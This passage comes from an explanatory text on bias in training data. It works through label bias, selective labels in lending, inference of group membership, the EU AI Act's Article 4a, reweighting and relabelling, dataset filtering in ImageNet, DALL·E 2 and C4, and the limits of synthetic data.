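But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, by an average of $1,801 a year for those with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less planned specialist care and surgery, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce this gap.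 If two people are equally sick, the one who will receive less care gets a lower score and is less likely to be offered more.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label:

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
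|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are defensible, and they differ fairly little in how much cost or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random within each band of scores.

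The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, but kept the same inputs and training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The 46.5% figure should be read cautiously because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available to a real model. The model trained on chronic conditions reached 26.7%. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label. They enter the records only after a doctor diagnoses them, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the study would understate the problem. The blood tests and blood pressure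 readings do at least show a gap in the same direction as the diagnoses.

### How to check a label

Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* could measure it because the hospital had a second set of outcomes to compare with the first. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that label bias does not show up in observational data without such a second set. A hospital that lacks one is in the same position as the bank that has only its officers' judgements. Some medical researchers have replaced the label, learning severity scores from patients' own reports instead of doctors' gradings.

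A biased label also undermines the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show why in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using arrests. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on whether people commit crimes, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But they are also more likely to be arrested again. A model that learns from arrests will therefore raise their score if it is given the neighbourhood, even though their risk of committing a crime is lower.

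They proved a general rule for the simplest case, in which one extra feature enters the model linearly. Leaving that feature out makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is correlated positively with the recorded label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. The designer can compute the first correlation from the data but generally has to assume the second, because the true outcome is missing. This makes the rule hard to apply mechanically, but using it requires the designer to state how the label came about.

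### Outcomes the bank never sees

Repayment is probably a better label than an officer's opinion, but repayment data are missing for applicants who were refused, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

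If the bank lends only to the 58 people its officers judged creditworthy, it never learns whether the other 30% of group A and 60% of group B would have repaid. Suppose 36 of the 42 borrowers in A repay, and 14 of the 16 in B. If all the refused applicants would have defaulted, the repayment rates for all applicants are 60% in A and 35% in B. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the rates are 90% and 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but the bank cannot tell from the repayment records alone which group is the better risk.

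Testing a model only on past borrowers can be misleading. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) examined 7,414 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank, of which only 44.9% led to a loan. The researchers compared predicted default risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. Since nobody knew whether applicants without loans would have defaulted, they used statistical models to generate artificial lending decisions and defaults for all applicants. They then trained various models as if outcomes were known only for funded applicants. For every method, testing on funded applicants alone made the disparity look smaller than it was among all applicants. For some methods, it also made the model look more accurate. Because the artificial defaults were extrapolated from real borrowers,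 the experiment shows that the problem can arise but is weaker evidence of its size at that bank.

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. One version trains a model on borrowers and uses its predictions for the people who were refused. In symbols, with X for the recorded facts about an applicant and Y for repayment, it assumes that

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, approved)

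This holds if officers used no relevant information beyond the recorded facts, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Either condition can easily fail. An officer may have refused somebody because of a worrying interview answer that was never recorded. And if officers refused all applicants without a credit history, the data include no comparable borrowers to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections for skewed samples often fail on selective labels even when the experts used no hidden information. They suggest drawing on cases where experts consistently agree. That seems sensible for an obvious diagnosis, but riskier in lending, where officers may all share the same prejudice.

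*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes using the differences between decision-makers. If a lenient and a strict loan officer receive similar applicants, the lenient officer's extra loans give some idea of whether the people refused by the strict officer would have repaid. When officers acted on information missing from the data, analysts can often obtain only a range of possible values, such as those *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives for certain measures of error. A bank could also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses in exchange for better data.

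### Asking, guessing and combining

To check this by group, the bank needs to know which group each person belongs to. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares ways to find out. Asking people probably gives the most accurate answers and leaves them some control over their data. But many will decline, especially if they don't see why a lender wants to know their ethnicity, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

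An organisation can instead have staff label people from photographs or documents. This fills more of the gaps, but it is less accurate and is expensive at scale, and some traits cannot be seen in a photograph. It can still suit a small audit of discrimination based on appearance, because such discrimination depends on how others perceive a person. Old datasets often mix labelling methods. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) used one dataset with self-reported race and another in which it was unclear whether people had reported their own race.

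Guessing group membership from names and addresses is easy, and Andrus and Villeneuve say this kind of inference is extremely common, although it carries some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy. In the earlier loan table with districts added, 50 of 55 applicants in the north belong to group A, and 35 of 45 in the south belong to group B. If a certain surname is three times as common in B as in A, then by Bayes' rule, having that name triples the odds of belonging to B. For a southern applicant with the name, the odds rise from 35:10 to 105:10, a probability of 91%. For a northern applicant, they rise from 5:50 to 15:50, or 23%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, the name is equally common in both districts.

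Wrong guesses make the measured gap too small in some cases and too large in others. If the bank guesses from district alone, counting every northerner as A and every southerner as B, it is right for 85 of the 100 applicants. It would then find that 67% of the applicants it counts as A and 47% of those it counts as B are creditworthy, a gap of 21 points when the real one is 30. For the model that approved everyone in the north and nobody in the south, the same guesses give a parity gap of 100 points when the real one is 71. The error is larger here because the model's decisions depend on the same feature as the guesses.

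Another option is to combine two datasets that have a column in common. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank with data on loan outcomes, savings and occupations, and a census with data on occupations and race. A program learns how each set of variables relates to occupation, then generates synthetic records containing all four variables. The two datasets alone do not determine how race relates to savings or loan outcomes, so the method needs an extra assumption. The simplest is that, among people with the same occupation, race is unrelated to either.

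The assumption that A and B are alike within each district can remove much of the gap the bank is looking for. If the bank combined its creditworthiness records with a census through the district column, 64% of the synthetic applicants in group A and 49% of those in group B would be creditworthy. That gap of about 15 points is half the real one.

Ramineni and colleagues got much better results when they split three standard datasets in two and rebuilt them. The fairness measures were close to those from the complete data. But the conditions were favourable. Both halves came from the same population, whereas a bank's customers may differ from the public. In one test, the shared column was family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife" and so reveal a good deal about sex.

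### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European law restricts the most direct of these methods. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for "providers", the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

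Providers of high-risk systems may still process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may rely on it only for the kinds of bias that the Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to look for. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor can therefore check it for ethnic bias itself.

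Everyone who uses the permission must meet six conditions, on top of the existing data protection rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the sensitive data, and the organisation protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
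- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition follows from the requirement of strict necessity. If the bank can find the bias with artificial records, it doesn't need to hold a list of its customers' ethnic origins, which somebody could steal or misuse. But the condition may be hard to judge, as the method of combining datasets shows. With synthetic applicants, the gap in the loan table would appear half its real size. They would therefore be a poor substitute for real applicants, but the bank could discover this only by comparing them with real people whose group it knew.

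The European Union justifies the extension as serving the public interest in protecting people from discrimination. It notes that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, or in systems outside the high-risk category, and gives the example of a scoring tool for permit applications that wrongly keeps some groups from a public service. According to a Council of the EU summary, the change was also meant to make it easier to comply with data protection law.

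The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of making the Act workable but insisted that this must not lower the protection of fundamental rights, Mondaq reports. In a joint opinion of January 2026, they asked that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text contains a strict necessity test, but its scope is very wide because it covers "other AI systems and models". Andrus and Villeneuve, writing before the change, object more broadly that collecting such data carries its own risks. A record of people's ethnicity can be used to discriminate against them, and a fairness programme can end up expanding surveillance of the groups it is supposed to help.

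The safeguards also have drawbacks. An organisation that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect them again to find out whether the bias has returned, and the ban on access by other parties could make outside audits harder. For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4a does not require organisations to look for bias. Companies may well prefer not to look, because finding discrimination without a plan to fix it can expose them to legal liability, as Andrus and Villeneuve point out.

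## Reweighting, relabelling and filtering existing data

Before training a model on its records, a bank that knows which demographic group each applicant belongs to can give some records more weight, change labels, or change other facts about applicants, such as income. Developers of image and language models, who collect hundreds of millions of pictures or web pages, more often delete the material they don't want. Deletion can remove insults and stereotypes, but it has also removed women and minorities from some of the best-known collections.

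### Counting some records more than others

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record a weight that depends on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the loan table, 60% of applicants belong to group A and 58% of all applicants are recorded as creditworthy. If the two were unrelated, creditworthy members of A would make up 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% of the records. They make up 42%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.348 / 0.42, or 0.83.

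| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, creditworthy | 42 | 0.83 | 34.8 |
| A, not creditworthy | 18 | 1.40 | 25.2 |
| B, creditworthy | 16 | 1.45 | 23.2 |
| B, not creditworthy | 24 | 0.70 | 16.8 |

The weighted share of creditworthy applicants is now 34.8 / 60 in group A and 23.2 / 40 in group B, which is 58% in both. No label has changed, and the groups keep their sizes. During training, a mistake about a creditworthy member of B counts 1.45 times as much as it would without weights. Some algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also describe a version that duplicates some records and drops others until the four rows contain about 35, 25, 23 and 17.

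Reweighting can work very well against a pure proxy. In the earlier example with districts, a model that saw only the district approved 83% of group A and 12.5% of group B, because most of A lived in the north. After reweighting, 58% of applicants in each district are creditworthy. The district no longer predicts creditworthiness, so the same kind of model approves everybody and the gap disappears. The model can also no longer choose between applicants, but it could do so before only because the district indicated their group.

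The result is different when a feature helps predict creditworthiness within each group. Suppose the bank trains its model on whether people have a steady job. In group A, 40 of the 60 applicants have one, and the officers judged 36 of those 40 creditworthy, along with 6 of the other 20. In group B, 15 of the 40 applicants have one, and the officers judged 12 of those 15 creditworthy, along with 4 of the other 25. Before reweighting, 87% of all applicants with a steady job are creditworthy, compared with 22% of those without. After reweighting, the figures are 86% and 24%. In both cases the model approves everyone with a steady job, which means 67% of group A and 37.5% of group B. The 29-point gap in approvals stays the same because the weights remove the link between group and label in the training data but not the link between group and job.

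Experiments on real data fall between these two cases. Kamiran and Calders used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of men who earned that much was 19 percentage points higher than the share of women. An ordinary decision tree (a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions) predicted high earnings for men more often than for women, with a gap of 16.5 points and an accuracy of 86.05%. The researchers then resampled the training data, choosing borderline records to duplicate or drop. The gap fell to 3.3 points and the accuracy to 84.3%. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy, though predicting low earnings for everybody would have scored about 76%. Plain reweighting and random resampling also reduced the gap, but they generally did less well than the methods that singled out borderline cases.

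### Changing the labels

Kamiran and Calders call their relabelling method "massaging". An algorithm first learns from the officers' judgements to rank all applicants by how likely they are to be creditworthy. The method then takes the highest-ranked people in group B whom the officers refused and relabels them as creditworthy, and relabels an equal number of the lowest-ranked approved people in group A as not creditworthy. The number of swaps that would close the gap is

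swaps = gap × size of A × size of B / total = 0.30 × 60 × 40 / 100 = 7.2

With seven swaps, 35 of 60 applicants in group A (58.3%) and 23 of 40 in group B (57.5%) count as creditworthy. The published rule rounds up to eight swaps, which gives 56.7% for A and a slightly higher 60% for B.

The same arithmetic sets a minimum price for parity. Kamiran and Calders proved that if a model starts out agreeing with every label, closing the gap without changing the total number of approvals costs at least

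2 × (share of A) × (share of B) × gap = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 14.4%

of its accuracy, which is 7.2 swaps with two changed decisions each. If the bank can approve more people than before, the minimum is 12%, for the 12 extra approvals that would bring group B up to A's rate. Real models usually pay less than this at first. Their scores show which decisions were close, and reversing a close decision sometimes corrects a mistake.

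But accuracy here means agreement with the officers. If they misjudged 12 people in group B, a model that disagrees with them about exactly those 12 is better than one that copies them, even though it scores only 88% against the records. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels. They still insist on it because any other measure would require them to assume which labels are wrong.

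Massaging assumes that the borderline cases are the doubtful ones, and it relies on a ranking learned from the same officers' decisions it is supposed to correct. If the officers marked people down for living in the south of the city, the ranking will place those people lower too. The applicants they treated most unfairly may then rank far below the border and stay refused. The method also assumes that the total number of favourable labels is about right, which makes sense for a bank with a fixed number of loans to give out. But if the officers' only errors were the 12 refusals in group B, eight swaps would correct at most eight of them and add eight new errors in group A.

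If the officers were right, all the swapped labels are false, whether the gap reflects past injustice or an acceptable difference. Reweighting leaves the labels true, but it still trains the model as if both groups were equally creditworthy. A model given only the group would assign everyone the same uncalibrated score of 0.58, and a bank that used it to set interest rates would overcharge group A and lose money on group B.

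### Repairing the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the labels alone and change everything else. Their method replaces each person's value for a feature, such as income, with a value that depends only on the person's rank within their own group. For each rank, it takes the median of the groups' values at that rank, which with two groups can be the midpoint. Some invented incomes show the effect:

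| Position within the group | Income in A | Income in B | Repaired income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 30,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Halfway | 40,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 60,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

After the repair, incomes have the same distribution in both groups, so income no longer reveals the group. People keep their income rank within each group. But if two people both earn 40,000, the model now receives 35,000 for the one in group A and 50,000 for the one in group B. A bank that finds this too drastic can move each value only part of the way. A half repair would give them 37,500 and 45,000.

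Feldman and colleagues also worked out how accurately a dataset can predict a person's group before a serious disparity becomes possible. They train an algorithm to guess each person's group from the other features, then average its error rates for the two groups. Random guessing would give 50%. If a model approves 40% of group B, and this is less than 80% of A's approval rate, then it must be possible to guess the group from the features with an average error of 45% or less. (In general, the threshold is one half minus an eighth of B's approval rate.) If nobody can guess that well, the features cannot produce a disparity of that size. The district fails this test by a wide margin, because guessing from it is wrong for 10 of 60 people in A and 5 of 40 in B, an average error of under 15%.

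The loss of accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Feldman and colleagues averaged a model's accuracy on people with the favourable label and its accuracy on people without it. On census income data, with sex as the protected attribute, a full repair lowered this average from about 74% to 72%. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Feldman and colleagues suspect that something in the German data is responsible, since other debiasing methods also lost accuracy on it.

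Repairing by rank assumes that people at the same position in their own groups are equally deserving, which fits both versions of the "we're all equal" view. The University of Texas has applied a similar idea in admissions, under a state law that guarantees places to the top tenth of every high school class, however much the schools differ. But if group B's lower incomes do make loans harder to repay, the repaired figures hide this from the bank and perhaps from the borrowers.

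The method also works only on features whose values can be ordered from low to high. It cannot repair a feature like the district, and Feldman and colleagues dropped such features from their experiments. It repairs features one at a time, so combinations of them may still reveal the group. The bank would also have to know each new applicant's group to convert their income, whereas reweighting and relabelling need the group only during training. This could rule the method out in countries that forbid lenders to use the protected attribute in decisions.

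### A recent lending test, and what researchers tend to study

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested reweighting on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Under a simple model without sensitive attributes, a marginalised group, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, received favourable outcomes at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. The model predicted default with an AUC of 0.734, where 0.5 is chance. A neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns, raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58.

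Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85, above the 0.8 threshold that some people take from the American 80 percent rule, and lowered the AUC by 0.011. That drop is about a fifth of the difference between the two models, so a lender could easily lose more accuracy by choosing a simpler model than by reweighting. The trade-off seems worthwhile for a bank that has already chosen parity as its goal. Because of selective labels, though, the AUC may be a poor measure of the model's accuracy for newly approved applicants. A better ratio also does not show whether the original gap came from errors in the data or from real differences in risk.

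Few researchers try to settle that question by improving the labels or gathering better evidence. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies that changed data to make models fairer. Of these, 35 altered existing data, six collected new data, and none did both. Of those that altered existing data, 23 removed or reduced the influence of records they considered harmful or low-quality, and 20 increased the number or influence of useful ones. Only 13 worked on the quality of labels, and seven on reducing misleading features such as proxies. Many studies are counted in more than one of these four groups.

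The review probably missed many publications, since Hort and colleagues found 123 on changing training data, counting only tabular data. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a researcher can download a standard dataset and resample it in an afternoon, while finding out whether an officer misjudged an applicant takes money, access and time. Deck and colleagues suggest that researchers avoid collecting data because it costs more and the benefit is hard to predict.

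### Removing categories of people from ImageNet

The labels themselves can also be unsuitable. ImageNet, a widely used image collection, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English nouns from the last century. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched. The full collection has 2,832 categories of people, although the version most researchers use has only three (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

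Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive, such as a slur, or that could cause offence when applied to a stranger's photograph, such as a religion or "orphan". The students flagged 1,593 categories, more than half, covering about 600,000 images. The researchers, who included some of ImageNet's creators, announced that they would remove them all.

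Yang and colleagues then asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the other 1,239 categories brings a picture to mind. Only 158 scored 4 or more. "Skier" scored 4.50 and "hobbyist" 1.20. A photograph cannot show that somebody is a philanthropist or comes from the Bahamas, but a search engine will return pictures anyway. These tend to be stereotypes, such as people in traditional Bahamian costume, and a model trained on them learns to recognise the costume. The researchers therefore recommended training only on the 158 categories, which contain about 134,000 images.

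Their scale only roughly measured what a photograph can show. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, perhaps because the workers were thinking of their own daughters, while unfamiliar words scored low whatever they meant. Categories that pass both tests can still contain stereotypes. For example, the pictures for "mother" mostly show women holding children. A small group at one university judged which categories were offensive, and Yang and colleagues planned to let the public report others.

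Deleting a category does not change who appears in the remaining ones, so Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in those pictures. They decided on ethical grounds not to publish these labels for individual photographs. Instead, they planned a website where users could choose a mix of people and receive a matching selection of images. Balancing a category this way discards pictures. A category with 90 pictures of men and 10 of women shrinks to 20 pictures if a user asks for equal numbers, unless someone collects or generates more pictures of women.

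### Filters that remove the wrong people

Filtering had a side effect when OpenAI built DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. The company had trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, which it then deleted from the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two smaller models, one trained on the filtered data and one on the original. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the original data generated more images of men than of women, and the model trained on the filtered data generated images of almost only men.

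Captions confirmed the problem, as filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original collection might have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might have flagged pictures of women more readily. It had also set the filters to catch nearly all prohibited images, reasoning that a developer can teach a model new things later but can hardly make it forget. As a result, the filters deleted about 5% of all the images, and most of the deleted images broke none of the company's rules.

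The remedy was a form of reweighting. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter deletes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI did not want to choose by hand which features to balance, so it trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the original or the filtered collection. Each picture then received the weight

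weight = P(original | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the original collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because the filter has made pictures like it scarce. The classifier had to be fairly weak, because a very strong one could have learned the filter's own rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1%.

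This formula, like the one for the loan table, divides the desired frequency by the actual one. Kamiran and Calders use theirs to make group and label unrelated, whereas OpenAI aimed only to restore the balance of the original collection, in which chief executives were already mostly men, and treated correcting that bias as out of scope. For the next version, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for particularly important types, such as graphic sexual images. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Making the filters more precise is probably the better fix where possible, because weights can only increase the influence of pictures that remain after filtering.

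Text filters can be much cruder. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, leaves out every page that contains any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, grouped by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

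The list removed 42% of the pages that a language classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. They recommended that developers stop using such lists on web data.

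The dialect classifier was trained on tweets and census data, so its results for ordinary web pages are approximate. It assigned only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 to African American English. Since the list had removed 42% of such pages, the share without it would still have been only about 0.1%. The list made the shortage worse, but dropping the list would leave most of the shortage in place.

Other filters have different effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven of them to samples of web pages from 2024 and counted the sentences about named people that each one removed:

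| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

"Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities with such origins in Western ones. The word list and the toxicity classifier affect women most, which is what Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude about filters in general, but these two remove little text. The two filters that compare pages with a model of good writing remove far more, and they remove men at a higher rate than women. The counts also cover only people prominent enough for Wikipedia, and don't measure who wrote the pages. A developer therefore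 has to measure the effect of its own filter on its own data. Outsiders can rarely do this because most companies no longer publish their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, and the recent ones tended to describe the filters only in general terms.

### What balanced images achieve

Even a balanced dataset can produce a biased model. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained image-recognition models on pictures in which every label, such as an object or an activity, appeared equally often with men and with women. The models still strengthened the association between labels and gender as much as models trained on unbalanced data did.

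The steady-job example helps explain how this can happen. A collection may have as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking, but the women's pictures may more often include children or a particular kind of kitchen. Nobody balanced these details because nobody labelled them, and a model can still use them. The bank can list and check every column in its table, but a photograph contains far more details than anyone could list, so balancing by label is likely to leave more of these differences in place.

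*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable but mixed result. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and many image generators and search tools build on them. The researchers balanced how often each gender appears in the training data and how strongly gender is associated with things such as occupations. Further training of a finished model on balanced data worked well against the tendency to favour one gender overall, but less well against the associations. Balancing tended to improve the models' ability to classify pictures but sometimes harmed their ability to find the right picture for a caption. This harm largely disappeared with better training data and a newer model design. How much accuracy is lost through balancing therefore depends partly on the rest of the system, just as it varied between datasets in the tests of feature repair.

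All these methods start from pictures that somebody else put on the web, usually without asking the people in them. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, by contrast contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people who agreed to take part. They come from 81 countries and areas, were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. They also described their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so researchers comparing error rates between groups do not have to guess the groups from faces, as Yang and colleagues' workers did.

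Recruiting people individually avoids several of the problems with filtering, since nobody has to decide afterwards which strangers' pictures are acceptable or how to label them. But it is slow and expensive, and DALL·E 2 trained on hundreds of millions of images. FHIBE is therefore meant for testing models. Developers can use it to show that a face detector misses some people more often than others, but they still have to find enough training pictures of those people to correct the detector.

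## Adding synthetic data for under-represented groups

A developer who cannot find enough pictures of some group of people can try to generate them, and a bank with few applicants from group B can try to generate more applicant records. A program called a generator learns from the real records and produces new ones that resemble them. This is meant to represent real people better without changing the pattern in the data. If 40% of group B are creditworthy, about 40% of the new B records should be too. A generator built to enforce a fairness rule would change that share deliberately.

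Reweighting only increases the influence of records already in the dataset. Developers hope that synthetic records can stand in for people missing from it. Whether they can depends mostly on where the generator gets its information.

### How generators work

SMOTE, a simple method from 2002, interpolates between neighbours. It takes a real record from the small group, finds the most similar records with the same label, picks one of them at random, and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two:

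new record = first record + u × (second record − first record), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

Suppose one creditworthy applicant in group B earns 20,000 and has been in their job for two years, and another earns 30,000 and has been in theirs for six. With u = 0.25, the synthetic applicant earns 22,500, has three years in the job and is labelled creditworthy. Interpolation cannot produce records outside the range of the existing ones, and a point halfway between two very different people may describe someone who could not exist.

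A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each column of a table to the columns that depend on it, with a set of probabilities for each column. In the earlier example, 15 of the 40 applicants in group B had a steady job, and the officers judged 80% of those creditworthy, against 16% of the others. To make a new B applicant, the program assigns a steady job with a probability of 37.5%. It then labels the applicant creditworthy with a probability of 80% if they have a steady job and 16% if they don't. Over many applicants, about 40% are labelled creditworthy, as in the records.

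BayesBoost generates synthetic medical data in two stages to better represent under-represented patients. According to *Comprehensive Exploration of Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), it first generates a dataset from a Bayesian network, trains a classifier on it and tests the classifier on real records. Where the classifier's predictions are uncertain, BayesBoost generates several similar records and adds them.

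Other generators use neural networks. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into records while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those records from real ones. Training adjusts the first network until the discriminator can do little better than guess. GANs can end up producing only a narrow range of records. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each real record into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the record from that list. Applying the same rebuilding step to new lists of numbers produces new records.

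Diffusion models now dominate image generation. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. If the network also receives the patient's diagnosis and demographic group with each training picture, a user can later request a specific combination, such as a chest X-ray of a woman with fluid in her lungs.

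A large language model can generate synthetic rows without being trained on the table. The user pastes some example rows into the prompt and asks for more like them. The model combines the examples with what it has learned from other text about the kind of people they describe.

### What 400 synthetic applicants add

Suppose the bank trains a generator on its 40 applicants from group B and adds 400 synthetic ones, 160 of them creditworthy. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, the standard error, is

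standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.40 and 40 real applicants, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points. With 440 records, it appears to be 2.3 points, and the 95% range, about two standard errors either side, appears to shrink from 25–55% to 35–45%. But the bank has observed no new applicants, so it knows no more about group B than before, and the correct standard error is still 7.7 points. If the generator draws each label at random with a 40% chance, it adds some noise, and the true standard error rises slightly to about 8.1 points.

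*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this for maximum likelihood estimation, a standard way of fitting statistical models. No method of generating data from one's own sample can add to the information in that sample. Synthetic data from another party can add some, but the analyst has to know how much information that party's real data contained. Otherwise the standard errors may be too small.

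The proof does not cover prediction, where the question is whether a model trained on the enlarged data makes fewer mistakes. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, define success as a lower error on the target population, meaning the people on whom somebody will use the finished model:

error on the target population (real + synthetic data) < error on the target population (real data only)

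They argue that a generator trained only on the developer's own data cannot reliably achieve this when those data differ systematically from the target population. Suppose many of the bank's future applicants in group B are self-employed, but none of the 40 are. The generator then has no data on how self-employed people repay loans. It also cannot correct wrong labels. If the officers wrongly refused 12 of the 40, a faithful generator will produce about 120 more wrongly refused applicants among the 400.

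Such a generator can still be of some use. If it copied the 40 applicants perfectly, adding 400 records would be equivalent to counting each real one 11 times, which could help if the model had been giving group B too little weight. Less exact copies may also keep a model from memorising the quirks of a few individuals. Kulynych and colleagues accept these benefits, but in the comparisons they cite, generators trained on the base data did about as well as simple duplication or SMOTE, or at most modestly better.

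Larger gains generally need a source outside the base data, such as another lender's records, a model trained on a much wider population, or expert knowledge. That source may also be an assumption. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) discusses an employer that wants to make up for a shortage of women in its hiring data. Someone has to assume how many women the employer unfairly passed over, and how closely the women who deserved an interview resemble the people it hired. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and the synthetic records cannot confirm them.

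### Testing on real people

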